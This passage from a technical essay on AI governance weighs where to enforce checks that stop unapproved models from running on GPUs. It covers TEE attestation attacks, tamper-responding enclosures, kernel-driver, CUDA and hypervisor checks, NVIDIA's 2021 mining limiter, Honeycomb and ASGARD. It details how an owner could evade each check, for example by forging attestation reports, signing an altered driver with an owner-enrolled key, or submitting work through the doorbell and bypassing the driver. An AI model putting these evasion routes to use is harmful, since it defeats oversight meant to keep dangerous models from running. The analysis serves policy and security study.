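The same news report covers Skyfall, a side-channel attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, and it reads secrets but does not forge reports. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine that they had modified to make the test easier. For a scheme based on key release, losing the key to a model's weights would be as bad as a forged report. According to the project's page, *SKYFALL*, the attack also recovers decrypted updates for the processor's internal code.

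| Attack | Access beyond the host's software | Equipment cost | Guarantee that failed | Effect on GPU attestation | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | About $50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory (Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP) | None shown | Out of scope |
| WireTap | Physical access | About $1,000 | Attestation (Intel SGX) | None shown | Out of scope |
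| TEE.fail | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Attestation (Intel SGX and TDX), secrecy (AMD SEV-SNP) | Unprotected work passed | Out of scope |
| DDRop | One brief visit | $159 | Integrity and attestation (Intel TDX), memory protection (Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP) | None shown | Coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD |
| Fabricked | None | None | Secrecy, integrity and attestation (AMD SEV-SNP) | None shown | Fixed |
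| Mior | None, beyond a plug-in device | No special equipment | Secrecy, integrity and attestation (AMD SEV-SNP) | None shown | Fix due December 2026 |
| Skyfall | None | None | Secrecy (AMD SEV-SNP) | None shown | Fix issued to server makers from November 2026 |

A finding of "none shown" offers little assurance, because any attack that forges the processor's report would also let an owner misrepresent the software that controls the GPU.

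An owner who benefits from a flaw can refuse the update that fixes it. Attestation limits this because the report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject outdated versions. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD uses this secret and the firmware version to derive the keys that sign attestation reports, so anyone with the secret can sign as if the chip were running the latest firmware.

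Vendors sometimes fix attacks that their threat models exclude. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against an attack that could run unapproved code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that the attack needs physical access and was out of scope, and calls the fix an extra layer of defence. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, says that AMD "has begun narrowing the category" of physical attacks that it leaves uncovered. A rule meant to bind the machine's owner could not rely on these voluntary fixes, since the vendor may decline to make the next one.

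### From one server to a thousand

Ansari argued for hardware rules on the grounds that even a state could not plausibly open and edit thousands of chips. TEE.fail weakens that argument because an owner can open one server, take its attestation key and sign forged reports on any number of other computers.

A verifier could respond by listing the processors it accepts and rejecting a key that appears in too many places. DDRop would get around that because each server would still report under its own identity. However, it needs a device in every server. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers would need 1,250 devices, if one per server is enough. The parts would cost about $199,000, less than 0.1% of the $300 million for the GPUs at $30,000 each. At 15 minutes per server, one technician could install them all in about 310 hours. The expense would not deter anyone who could afford the cluster,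 but the risk of being caught might.

After TEE.fail, several blockchain networks began checking where machines are located or accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings, and Chuang and colleagues recommend both measures. Attestation alone cannot establish location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection it arrives on. None stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine while the client verified a legitimate one.

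Location checks also require trusting whoever runs the building instead of the chip. A regulator might accept a large cloud company in that role, but a person with a server at home has no independent party to vouch for the room.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

The alternative is to protect the machine against being opened. The simplest method is a tamper-evident enclosure, such as a case with seals or a coating that nobody can remove without leaving marks. It does not stop the owner from opening the machine, and it works only if an inspector examines the case before the owner can repair or copy the seal.

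A tamper-responding enclosure reacts to tampering without an inspector present. Typically, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics, and a circuit monitors the mesh. If someone cuts or drills through it, the circuit erases the secret keys inside, so the device can no longer sign reports or decrypt models. The circuit needs power at all times, even in a warehouse or a lorry, so these devices usually contain a battery.

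A device can also derive its key from the enclosure. Each mesh has tiny electrical irregularities from its manufacture, which the device measures every time it starts and uses to compute the key. A hole changes the measurements, so the device computes the wrong key. This needs no battery, and no key exists to steal while the power is off. But heat and ageing also change the measurements, so the device has to tolerate small differences. The more it tolerates, the larger the hole an intruder can make unnoticed.

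FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for hardware and software that protect cryptographic keys, has four levels. For hardware, Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, and Level 3 also requires the device to respond when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets. It also requires protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, which some fault-injection attacks rely on. Banks use Level 4 devices to guard payment keys.

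Chip makers can build physical protection when customers want it. On 12 November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips (press release reproduced in TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that the protection extends to the back of the silicon. These chips are meant for embedded systems, and the large accelerators in data centres have nothing comparable.

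Sealing only the GPU in an enclosure would not have stopped TEE.fail or DDRop, which targeted the connection between the host's processor and its memory. If the check runs in a confidential virtual machine, the enclosure must contain the processor, its memory and the GPUs, which is most of the server.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Banks' security modules typically use tens of watts, whereas a current AI accelerator gives off 1,000 watts or more, and all of that heat has to leave the enclosure. Suppose a mesh set in ordinary resin, 1 mm thick, covered a cooling surface of 100 square centimetres. Resin conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so the temperature difference across it would be

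1,000 W × 0.001 m ÷ (0.2 W/m·K × 0.01 m²) = 500 °C.

A resin that conducted heat five times better would still leave a temperature difference of 100 °C, so the mesh cannot cover the path the heat takes out. A metal plate can carry the heat out, but then the designer must detect an intruder who cuts through or around it.

Liquid cooling needs openings for pipes. If the water warms by 10 °C, each 1,000-watt chip needs about 1.4 litres a minute, and a server with eight chips needs about 11.5. Bends and internal baffles can make it harder to push a tool through a pipe, but they also restrict the flow and add places where leaks can occur.

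A technician who replaces a failed memory module has to open the enclosure, which erases the keys. If 5% of the 1,250 servers need such a repair each year, someone the regulator trusts must inspect and re-key about 60 servers. The owner could also use a genuine repair as cover for installing a device, so the inspection would have to be thorough. Replacing the whole server would avoid this, but would mean discarding working GPUs or sending them back to the factory.

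False alarms would probably be more frequent, since vibration, a power fault or a failing sensor can trigger the response. With one false alarm per enclosure every ten years, the cluster would lose a server's keys about every three days. Each time, work on that server would stop and the inspector would have to decide whether someone had attacked it. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but give careful intruders a better chance of avoiding detection.

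Building the rule into the chip's circuits would avoid most of these difficulties. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers chips with a single model's weights fused into the metal. Such a chip can run only that model, so it doesn't need a check to reject others. But it needs its own manufacturing process and can't adapt to changes in model design, and she doubts it would meet the industry's needs.

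### Companies and states

Whether imperfect physical protection is good enough depends on who might cheat and how much they need to cheat to benefit. A company that wanted to evade the rule across a large cluster would have to involve technicians, hide its purchases and keep the altered servers away from inspectors. If it had fitted devices to 10% of its 1,250 servers, an inspector who opened 30 servers at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. That risk may be enough to deter a company with a business to lose, in which case the enclosure only has to make tampering slow and visible.

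If the company altered just one server, the same inspection would have a 2.4% chance of finding it, and one server is enough to run an altered open-weight model.

A state has advantages that a company lacks. It can order staff to keep silent, delay inspectors and intercept servers before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues list supply-chain tampering and legally compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a machine. The designs for their device are public. A state could also buy the same servers and enclosures and practise until it could open one without setting off an alarm. It could also afford laboratory attacks on the chips themselves, which are not possible with cheap equipment.

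States also have reason to distrust the chip's maker. According to the primer on SEV-SNP, users must trust that AMD put no back door in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys secure and that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws. A government is unlikely to place that trust in a company under a rival's jurisdiction. Gloria Z is hopeful that demand for private AI services will fund better TEEs, but regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using them for AI governance. An enclosure makes auditing harder, because inspectors cannot open it to examine the chip without destroying the keys. Agreements between rival states would therefore need to supplement the enclosure with inspections, or with verification methods that do not depend on trusting the chips.

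## What does a check in the kernel driver gain and lose?

The kernel driver is the cheapest practical place for an execution check, because NVIDIA could add one in a software update without changing a chip or sealing a server. The driver also runs with the operating system's privileges, so an ordinary user cannot edit it as they could a library inside their own program. But most of the GPU's work bypasses the driver, and the machine's administrator can replace the driver.

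### What passes through the driver

A program cannot use an NVIDIA GPU until the kernel driver has created a channel for it. A channel combines a command queue with a map of the GPU memory that the commands may use. The driver knows which process asked for the channel and how much memory the process has reserved. It also divides the GPU's time among programs and moves data into GPU memory when a GPU kernel needs it.

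A check could refuse a channel to any process that has not presented an approved model, which would keep that process off the GPU. It could also limit how much memory a process reserves. The forum author wanted to exempt weak models from certification, and a memory limit could roughly separate weak models from strong ones, since a 140 GB model does not fit in a 20 GB allowance. However, storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the model to 35 GB, and a user could split it across several processes, each within the limit.

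Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *gpu_ext* that engineers can add rules to NVIDIA's open driver. They added hooks, points where the driver runs a small program that the administrator supplies. These programs use eBPF, a Linux technology that verifies such code before running it inside the operating system. The programs controlled which data stayed in GPU memory and which job ran next, and raised throughput by up to 4.8 times. The administrator could replace them without restarting any application. This is useful for making jobs faster, but in an execution check it would let the administrator change the rules while the machine is running.

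The driver has much less information about the computation. It manages memory in blocks of, for example, 2 MB, without the names or shapes of the tensors inside them. The GPU's hardware controls how a kernel's threads are distributed. Zheng and colleagues call this scheduling "invisible and uncontrollable from the host", and had to insert code into the GPU kernels to observe it. NVIDIA's driver also does not require programs to register GPU kernels for approval.

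### Launches that skip the driver

Once a channel exists, the user-space library submits work through the GPU's doorbell register without calling the driver. NVIDIA designed the hardware to allow this, and its manual describes the register as "accessible to usermode drivers".

One doorbell write can start a lot of work. Yan and colleagues tested CUDA Graphs, a feature that stores a sequence of operations so that a program can launch them together. With CUDA 13.0, a chain of 2,000 GPU kernels needed one doorbell write and 2,216 bytes of commands. That is about one byte per kernel, far too little to identify the kernels or their data. The library had uploaded the rest of the description earlier. CUDA 11.8 needed 45,476 bytes and several doorbell writes for the same chain, so the newer version leaves a driver even less to inspect at each launch. Many of the commands also use internal terms whose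 meaning NVIDIA does not publish.

Microsoft and AMD are also taking the kernel driver out of work submission. Microsoft describes a Windows feature, still under development in version 24H2 of Windows 11, in which the kernel driver "isn't involved or aware when work is submitted". The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes AMD's version, in which the kernel driver validates a queue when an application creates it, and the application then sends work straight to the GPU's firmware.

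A vendor could close this route by making the kernel driver submit all work. Windows drivers that offer the new method must still support the older one, in which the operating system submits each batch. AMD's graphics driver has a setting that allows only kernel-managed queues. Microsoft also provides a call that notifies the driver of each submission, but recommends it only for infrequent use, because the extra round trip defeats the purpose of the feature.

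The delay would probably be tolerable for language models. The 80-layer model from the earlier example runs 8,000 GPU kernels a second. If every launch needed a 5-microsecond call to the driver, the calls would take 40 milliseconds of every second, or 4%. Launching all the kernels for one token as a single graph would reduce the number of calls to 20 a second. Inspecting each batch would take additional time.

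Working out what the commands do would be harder in the kernel driver. The driver does set up the GPU's memory maps, so it can find the code and data that a command refers to and hash them. It could also mark approved weights as read-only, so that the user's later commands could not change them. But a running model also needs writable memory, for example to hold intermediate results from the conversation so far, and a GPU kernel could read unapproved weights from that memory. The check would therefore have to approve the GPU kernels too.

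### An allowlist that NVIDIA already ships

NVIDIA already ships a driver check for a smaller accelerator, the Programmable Vision Accelerator (PVA), which processes images on the company's Jetson modules for robots and cameras and on its DRIVE computers for cars. Applications must register a PVA program with the driver before running it, so the driver can reject the program at that point.

NVIDIA's *VPU Application Signing* describes how the check works:

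1. A developer compiles the programs, and a script writes an entry for each one into an allowlist file.
2. An administrator installs the file. On Jetson, a tool merges it with other developers' files into one list for the whole system.
3. When an application tries to register a program, the driver looks for it in the list. If it is missing, the registration fails.

NVIDIA calls the entries "signatures", but the documented steps involve no private key, so they work like digests. Exact matching is practical here because developers compile PVA programs in advance and a finished product runs the same ones for a long time. The list covers only programs, so it could not distinguish between sets of model weights.

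The administrator decides what goes on the allowlist. A container can also come with its own allowlist, which the system adds when the container starts and removes when it stops. An allowlist helps an owner keep out programs that nobody meant to install, but it doesn't help a regulator, because no outsider has to approve an entry.

NVIDIA has also relaxed the default. According to an older edition of its *PVA Authentication*, a guide for Jetson users, the hardware ran only signed code unless a privileged user overrode the check. In the current edition, the check is off until a privileged user turns it on. The change came with driver version 2007 (not the year). Both editions mention incorrect registration as a possible cause of errors, and complaints about such errors may have prompted the change.

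How easily someone can turn the check off depends on the operating system. Some DRIVE computers run QNX, an operating system for safety-critical equipment.

| System | Where the allowlist is | How to change or disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson | Files in a system directory | One administrator command |
| DRIVE with Linux | A file in the firmware directory | A debug setting, with administrator rights; some production devices lack the setting and have a read-only file system |
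| DRIVE with standard QNX, or the safety build with debugging added | A default list | A debug setting that disables the check or loads another list |
| DRIVE with the QNX safety build, in production | Inside the system image | Rebuild the image and flash the device again |

The production safety build makes the same comparison as the others, but its list is part of the image that the manufacturer writes to the device. If the device's secure boot also accepts only images signed by the carmaker, the car's owner cannot change the list. However, every new program needs a new image, which is acceptable for a carmaker between releases but not for a research group that writes new GPU kernels every day.

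### Signed drivers and the owner's keys

An administrator who cannot switch off a driver's check can try to load a driver that lacks it. Linux loads drivers as kernel modules, and it can block such a driver by requiring a valid signature on every module. NVIDIA's *Kernel Module Signing* describes two modes. In permissive mode, Linux loads an unsigned module and marks the running kernel as "tainted", while in enforcing mode it refuses the module. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility* lists the mode as a build option, so whoever builds the kernel can choose the permissive one.

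Secure boot on the host protects that choice by verifying the operating system, which then verifies the GPU driver. An intruder who gains administrator rights over a network can no longer swap in a driver that lacks the check, unless they find a flaw in signed code or obtain a trusted key.

The owner has an easier way around this, because secure boot on ordinary PCs and servers lets people add their own keys, which Linux users call machine owner keys. People often add them for legitimate reasons. *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025) explains that GPU drivers are usually not part of a Linux distribution, so a system with secure boot refuses to load one that was installed manually.

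NVIDIA's installer therefore accepts the owner's own key pair for signing the driver. The owner then confirms the new key on a screen that appears during a restart, as Fedora's *Machine Owner Key Enrollment* shows. NVIDIA's guide to secure boot says the list of these keys is persistent, so the owner needs to confirm each key only once.

The confirmation screen is a good defence against a remote intruder, who usually cannot press keys while the machine starts, but it does not stop the owner. If NVIDIA put an execution check in its open driver, the owner could delete the check from the published source code, compile the rest and sign the result. The machine would then load the altered driver with secure boot fully on.

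Someone who rents a GPU can do the same inside a virtual machine. Strzelczyk and Eidelman describe how Google Cloud customers create a certificate, sign the driver with it and add the certificate to the trusted list in their disk image. A script does this in up to 30 minutes. Google leaves secure boot off unless the customer enables it.

A regulator could instead require drivers signed by a vendor. NVIDIA has offered signed packages of precompiled drivers for one version of Red Hat's Linux, so customers using that version do not need their own keys. But the requirement would work only if the owner could neither add keys nor turn off secure boot, or if the GPU itself worked only with vendor-signed drivers. Current data-centre GPUs do not appear to have this restriction. The developer who loaded a modified kernel driver still passed NVIDIA's attestation, and Linux includes an independent driver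 for NVIDIA GPUs, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*.

NVIDIA has been giving owners more control over the driver. It first released the source code in May 2022 (Armstrong, 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*). If NVIDIA made its newest GPUs reject every driver it hadn't signed, owners could no longer use their own builds, which NVIDIA now explains how to make. NVIDIA's confidential computing also works only with the open driver, although in that setting a verifier can reject a modified build.

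### The 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, NVIDIA shipped a driver that restricted what buyers could do with their own GPUs, because cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the drivers for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by about half. NVIDIA would sell miners a separate product.

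The limiter recognised a type of work by its characteristics and slowed it down, without comparing the work with an approved reference. But like an execution check, it had to withstand owners who wanted to remove it.

NVIDIA said it had planned for this. Bryan Del Rizzo, its head of communications, wrote on 19 February that the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and that "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware prevented its removal (the message is reproduced in TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter*). According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*, NVIDIA also said that going back to an older driver would not restore the mining speed. Every driver released for the card up to then contained the limiter.

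In March 2021, NVIDIA released a driver that lifted the RTX 3060's limit on cryptocurrency mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that version 470.05, meant for developers and Windows testers, lacked the complete limiting code. Signature checks on the driver and the card's firmware protected the limit, but the card accepted this driver because NVIDIA had signed it.

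NVIDIA told PC Gamer, as quoted in *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The company withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. It had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. Two things limited the damage. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, and another of the limiter's checks, on the width of the card's connection to the computer, still worked.

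NVIDIA restored the limiter in version 466.27, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports. In 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining, and new drivers for Windows and Linux removed the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. A tester for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* mined a related currency on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the rate rose from 75 million hashes a second with the old driver to 103 million with the new one, an increase of about 37%. Because drivers are easy to update, a company that can add a restriction to cards already sold can also remove it.

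The March mistake exposed a weakness that would also affect an execution check. A signature shows that NVIDIA approved a driver, but not that the driver contains the check. NVIDIA could reduce the risk by testing for the check before signing any driver, and by signing development builds with a separate key that ordinary cards reject. Rollback protection would have helped only on cards whose owners installed a later driver. An expiry date would have ended the use of version 470.05, but it would also disable the GPU of anyone who missed an update.

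Ethereum mining was easier to detect than a forbidden AI model would be. Every miner had to compute the same published algorithm, so NVIDIA could look for its characteristics. But a model fine-tuned to remove its safeguards can perform the same sequence of operations as the approved original, with different weights.

### Would a check in CUDA be enough?

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes putting the certificate check in CUDA and gives a reasonable argument for it. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so the buyer of a new GPU could not avoid the check by keeping old software. People could still run a large new model on a cluster of older GPUs, but according to the proposal this would be less efficient and more expensive.

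NVIDIA's installation rules support the argument because they require the user-space software and the kernel driver to come from the same release, so an owner cannot simply combine an old CUDA library with a new driver. The RTX 3060 also supports it, since buyers had no driver without the limiter until NVIDIA released one by mistake. If a driver without the check did leak, it would work only on the GPUs it supported, and NVIDIA could release only drivers with the check for the next generation.

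The author also points out that NVIDIA could deliver the check in the next CUDA version, whereas a new security component inside the accelerator would take years to spread. CUDA also receives each request to copy data or launch a GPU kernel, so it has more to inspect than the kernel driver does. Its source code is still closed, so an owner cannot just delete the check and recompile. When NVIDIA published the kernel driver's code in 2022, it kept the user-space components closed.

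The weakness of the argument is that a new GPU needs a recent version of CUDA, but users can modify that version. They can change the library's requests inside their own process, as Xu and colleagues did, or bypass the library, as Yan and colleagues did when they sent their own copy commands to the GPU. The GPU cannot identify which software wrote the commands in its queue. Closed source code makes the first modification slower, but one skilled person could publish a modified library for everyone else. NVIDIA could force that person to start again by changing the library with each release, which would delay owners of the newest GPUs but not stop them.

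An update also wouldn't reach everyone, because GPUs already in use work with the CUDA versions their owners have today, and those owners can decline a new one. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that NVIDIA did not try to restrict existing cards when it introduced the mining limiter. The owner of an existing server with eight H100s could run an altered copy of the 140 GB model until the hardware wore out.

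A check in CUDA would still stop people who load a refused model by accident or give up at the first error message. It may be worth having for that alone, since it would cost little. A check in the kernel driver would also restrain users without administrator rights, such as students on a university's cluster, provided that all work sent to the GPU went through the driver. The university could still remove the check unless the GPU verified the driver's signature, as the RTX 3060 did, and NVIDIA kept control of which drivers it signed.

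## What does a check in the hypervisor gain and lose?

A customer who rents a virtual machine can replace its kernel driver but not the hypervisor underneath. A cloud provider could therefore put an execution check in the hypervisor and apply it to every customer, whatever driver they install. But hypervisors normally don't intercept the GPU's work, because that would slow it down, and confidential computing is designed to block their access to it.

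### How a hypervisor controls a device

The operating system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, manages what it treats as physical memory. The hypervisor translates the guest's addresses a second time, into the machine's real addresses, using tables that the guest cannot change. The guest can reach only the memory listed in those tables.

The same tables control access to devices. A processor operates a device by reading and writing the device's registers, which have addresses as memory does. If the hypervisor lists the registers in a guest's tables, the guest can use the device directly. If it leaves them out, every attempt to use them pauses the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor, which can carry out the request, change it or refuse it.

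A GPU also reads and writes the host's memory by itself, for example to fetch commands. A circuit called the IOMMU translates the addresses the GPU uses. The hypervisor sets the IOMMU's tables too, so that a guest can't instruct its GPU to copy another customer's data.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for assigning an accelerator safely. The hypervisor must have sole control of the tables and other sensitive interfaces, only one virtual machine may hold the accelerator at a time, and no data may remain in it afterwards. The hypervisor clears this data by resetting the accelerator before another virtual machine gets it. These controls already allow crude enforcement, since the hypervisor can withhold the GPU from a virtual machine altogether.

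### Direct assignment and mediated access

Direct assignment gives the guest access to the GPU's registers, including the doorbell that signals new work. Jobs then run at almost full speed because the hypervisor is not involved. The hypervisor can check the virtual machine when it assigns the GPU, but it is not notified if the customer later loads a different model. Searching the guest's memory for weights would not solve this problem, because the guest could change them after the search.

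With mediated access, requests go through the hypervisor or other software that the provider controls. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) cites gVirt, a system that inspects buffers of GPU commands as guests submit them. A check at that point could block a batch before it reaches the GPU, but the commands would be as hard to interpret there as in the kernel driver.

API remoting could give the check more information. The guest forwards its GPU library calls to a copy of the library outside the virtual machine, which carries them out. This would remove the main weakness of putting the check in CUDA, because the customer could not edit the copy that communicates with the GPU. However, the provider would have to support every function that customers need, and large transfers would take a longer route. Moon and colleagues note that remoting and similar methods make a GPU easier to share than direct assignment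 does, but that isolating users from one another remains difficult. Imitating the whole device in software is also possible, but slow.

A mediated check also has to examine complete jobs. El-Hadedy simulated a check that approved each register write separately, and it let through jobs that mixed writes from two approved jobs. A rule that held back every write until the whole job had passed let none of these mixed jobs through. A hypervisor would also need to hold back a batch of commands until the whole batch had passed, and to copy the batch into memory the guest can't access before inspecting it.

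### How Honeycomb checks GPU binaries

The best-documented system for checking GPU programs before they run is the one that Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built for an AMD graphics card. It lets applications that do not trust each other share one GPU, even if an attacker controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and GPU driver. Honeycomb does not compare programs with an allowlist. Instead, a program called the validator analyses the compiled code of each GPU kernel and tries to prove three properties:

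- The kernel never reads a hardware register that has no defined value.
- Every memory access stays within the regions that the kernel may use for that purpose.
- Execution starts at the proper entry point, and every jump leads to a valid place in the code.

For example, a kernel might fill an array with a number, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each of these 32,768 threads writes 4 bytes, so the kernel writes 131,072 bytes from the array's starting address. The validator cannot determine that address in advance, so it relies on a precondition that the array starts at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the application's private memory. If the precondition holds, no thread can write past the top.

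Honeycomb enforces the result with a security monitor inside the application's confidential virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP provides several privilege levels within such a machine, and the monitor runs at a higher one than the guest's operating system. A kernel reaches the GPU as follows:

1. The application asks to load a GPU binary, and the monitor runs the validator on it.
2. If the kernels pass, the monitor copies them into memory that the application's kernels cannot modify, and records their preconditions.
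3. When the application launches a kernel, the monitor tests the actual arguments against the preconditions. It then writes the launch into the command queue, which the application cannot access.

A second monitor is a small hypervisor that sits beneath the operating system and its GPU driver. It intercepts the driver's traffic to the GPU, tracks which application owns each page of GPU memory, and blocks improper sharing. It also makes the driver perform the GPU's startup steps in the right order. AMD publishes no specification for this sequence, so Mai and colleagues recorded it on a working machine and studied the driver's source code. In the process they found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers fixed.

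The two monitors remove the operating system's kernel and the GPU driver from the trusted computing base. This leaves 82,738 lines of code, about 18 times fewer than the roughly 1.5 million in the Linux kernel and AMD driver. More than 50,000 of the remaining lines belong to the runtime of Rust, the programming language used. The validator has only 12,299 lines because its designers kept its analysis simple. A theorem prover such as Z3 could have supported a more powerful analysis, but Z3 alone has about 525,000 lines. Honeycomb's total is probably still too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required, though it is much closer than a normal driver stack.

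### Honeycomb's costs and limits

Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb with 23 applications on an AMD RX 6900 XT, a gaming card with 16 GB of memory. Run times ranged from 0.89 to 1.27 times those on ordinary Linux. Some programs ran faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver. The language model BERT took 2% longer, and training a small GPT model took no longer.

Validation happens once, when a program loads. The slowest kernel took about 30 milliseconds to validate, and all the kernels for training the GPT model took 162 milliseconds in total. Each launch then took about 8 microseconds longer, or about 12 in a test with an empty kernel. For the 80-layer model from the earlier examples, which launches 8,000 kernels a second, that would add 64 to 96 milliseconds of work per second. The actual slowdown could be smaller, because the GPU can run earlier kernels in the meantime.

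Copying data is slower because Honeycomb encrypts everything that passes between the host and the GPU. This reduced the peak transfer rate from 10.6 to 2.2 GB per second. At those rates, loading the 140 GB model would take about 64 seconds instead of 13.

Developers also have to adapt their programs. Each matrix-multiplication kernel needs 30 preconditions, which a script can generate. The validator cannot follow an access whose address depends on a value in memory, so the developer must add a test that runs inside the kernel. BERT and an image classifier needed none of these tests, while the GPT training program needed 44. Developers sometimes had to rewrite an expression because the compiler had optimised it into a form the validator did not recognise. Getting frameworks such as PyTorch to use the validated kernels was harder than writing the preconditions, and Mai and colleagues eventually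 modified the software underneath the framework instead.

The prototype did not implement the whole design. The virtual machine containing the GPU driver ran without SEV-SNP's protection because of difficulties assigning the graphics card to it.

The larger limitation for an execution check is that Honeycomb only proves that a kernel respects memory boundaries. It doesn't check whether anyone has approved the work, so an altered model would pass. But the method could help with two problems that digests don't solve. It can admit a newly compiled kernel that no allowlist contains, and it can guarantee that no kernel overwrites approved weights in read-only memory. The check would still have to keep unapproved weights out of the application's private memory.

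### Later work on GPU programs

Three years later, this approach has not spread far. Wang and colleagues surveyed 51 accelerator TEEs and observed that few have reached real-world use and only 12 have published source code. They criticise Honeycomb for adding about 22,000 lines of code to a privileged component that is normally small, and for depending on AMD's privilege levels, which other processors lack. They also list XpuTEE, a 2025 design that protects older NVIDIA GPUs by adding about 6,000 lines of code at the hypervisor level on Intel machines.

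*WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds checks to NVIDIA's compiled GPU code at load time. Across 77 binaries, the system classified 51,621 places where a program jumps, calls or returns. Where it can work out the legitimate destinations, it inserts a check that stops the program before it goes anywhere else. This protects a non-malicious program from malicious input, but it assumes that the program's author is not trying to evade the check and that the host and driver are trustworthy, so it would not restrain a customer who writes hostile kernels.

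### Protecting models on phones and small devices

Virtualisation can also protect a model on a device whose accelerator has no TEE of its own. Moon and colleagues built ASGARD for a Rockchip processor with a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for AI models. ASGARD is meant to keep an app developer's model secret from the device's main operating system, even if an attacker controls that system.

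ASGARD divides the hypervisor into two parts. A small trusted part controls the memory tables, the IOMMU and the NPU's reset, while the larger part, which manages resources, stays in the main operating system. The model runs in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the NPU. The main operating system can take the NPU back at any time, but the trusted part first erases the protected data. ASGARD added about 2,200 lines of code to a trusted part of about 12,000, and the manufacturer's NPU driver needed no changes.

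Protection made a small image-recognition model, MobileNetV1, 2.01% slower from request to answer, including the time to reassign the NPU. Other models slowed down more because the NPU does not support all their operations. Each time it meets one that it can't perform, it interrupts the processor, and the interrupt has to pass through the main operating system. Delivering an interrupt took 3.7 times as long with ASGARD. Moon and colleagues reduced the number of interruptions by grouping the unsupported operations together:

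| Model | Interruptions before and after grouping | Change in run time before grouping | Change in run time after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 (object detection) | 13, then 2 | +3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 (object detection) | 18, then 10 | +2.11% | +0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder (text) | 26, then 16 | +15.16% | +6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder (text) | 38, then 20 | +33.88% | +3.26% |

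These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about a data-centre GPU. The experiment does show that a hypervisor can control an accelerator securely without inspecting each job. ASGARD does not defend against physical attacks. Its protected virtual machine starts only if the model's provider has signed the virtual machine's image and the device is locked to the manufacturer's software.

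### The conflict with confidential computing

A hypervisor has to read jobs to inspect them, which confidential computing is designed to prevent. The hardware encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory and, as Oracle explains, clears the processor's state each time control leaves the machine. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the encrypted traffic on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs includes command buffers and GPU kernels as well as data. A hypervisor that intercepted a job would therefore get only ciphertext.

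The provider can still refuse to start a workload or shut it down, but it would have to decide without knowing which model the workload contains. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes TEEs as a compromise that protects the computation but leaves management functions to the provider's software. In the design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the protected guest even downloads and unpacks container images, so the host cannot inspect them, although the same document acknowledges that providers can't assume a customer's workload is harmless.

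Some indirect evidence about the model would remain. In ASGARD, the main operating system can learn something about a model's structure from the timing of the NPU's interrupts, though not its weights. A cloud hypervisor could probably estimate a model's size from the amount of encrypted data sent to the GPU. It might use that estimate to enforce a rough size limit, but could not use it to tell an approved model from a fine-tuned copy.

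This conflict does not yet affect most clouds. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that most still rely on older accelerators without confidential computing, so their hypervisors can inspect traffic. Customers can attach some of these older GPUs to confidential virtual machines. Sato, Uranami and colleagues found that AMD's SEV-SNP supports this but Intel's TDX does not yet. They say that adding it to TDX could create much more overhead because the hypervisor would have to take part more often. An older GPU cannot decrypt the guest's private memory, so the guest has to place the GPU's data in shared memory, where the hypervisor can read it.

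### Moving the check inside the guest

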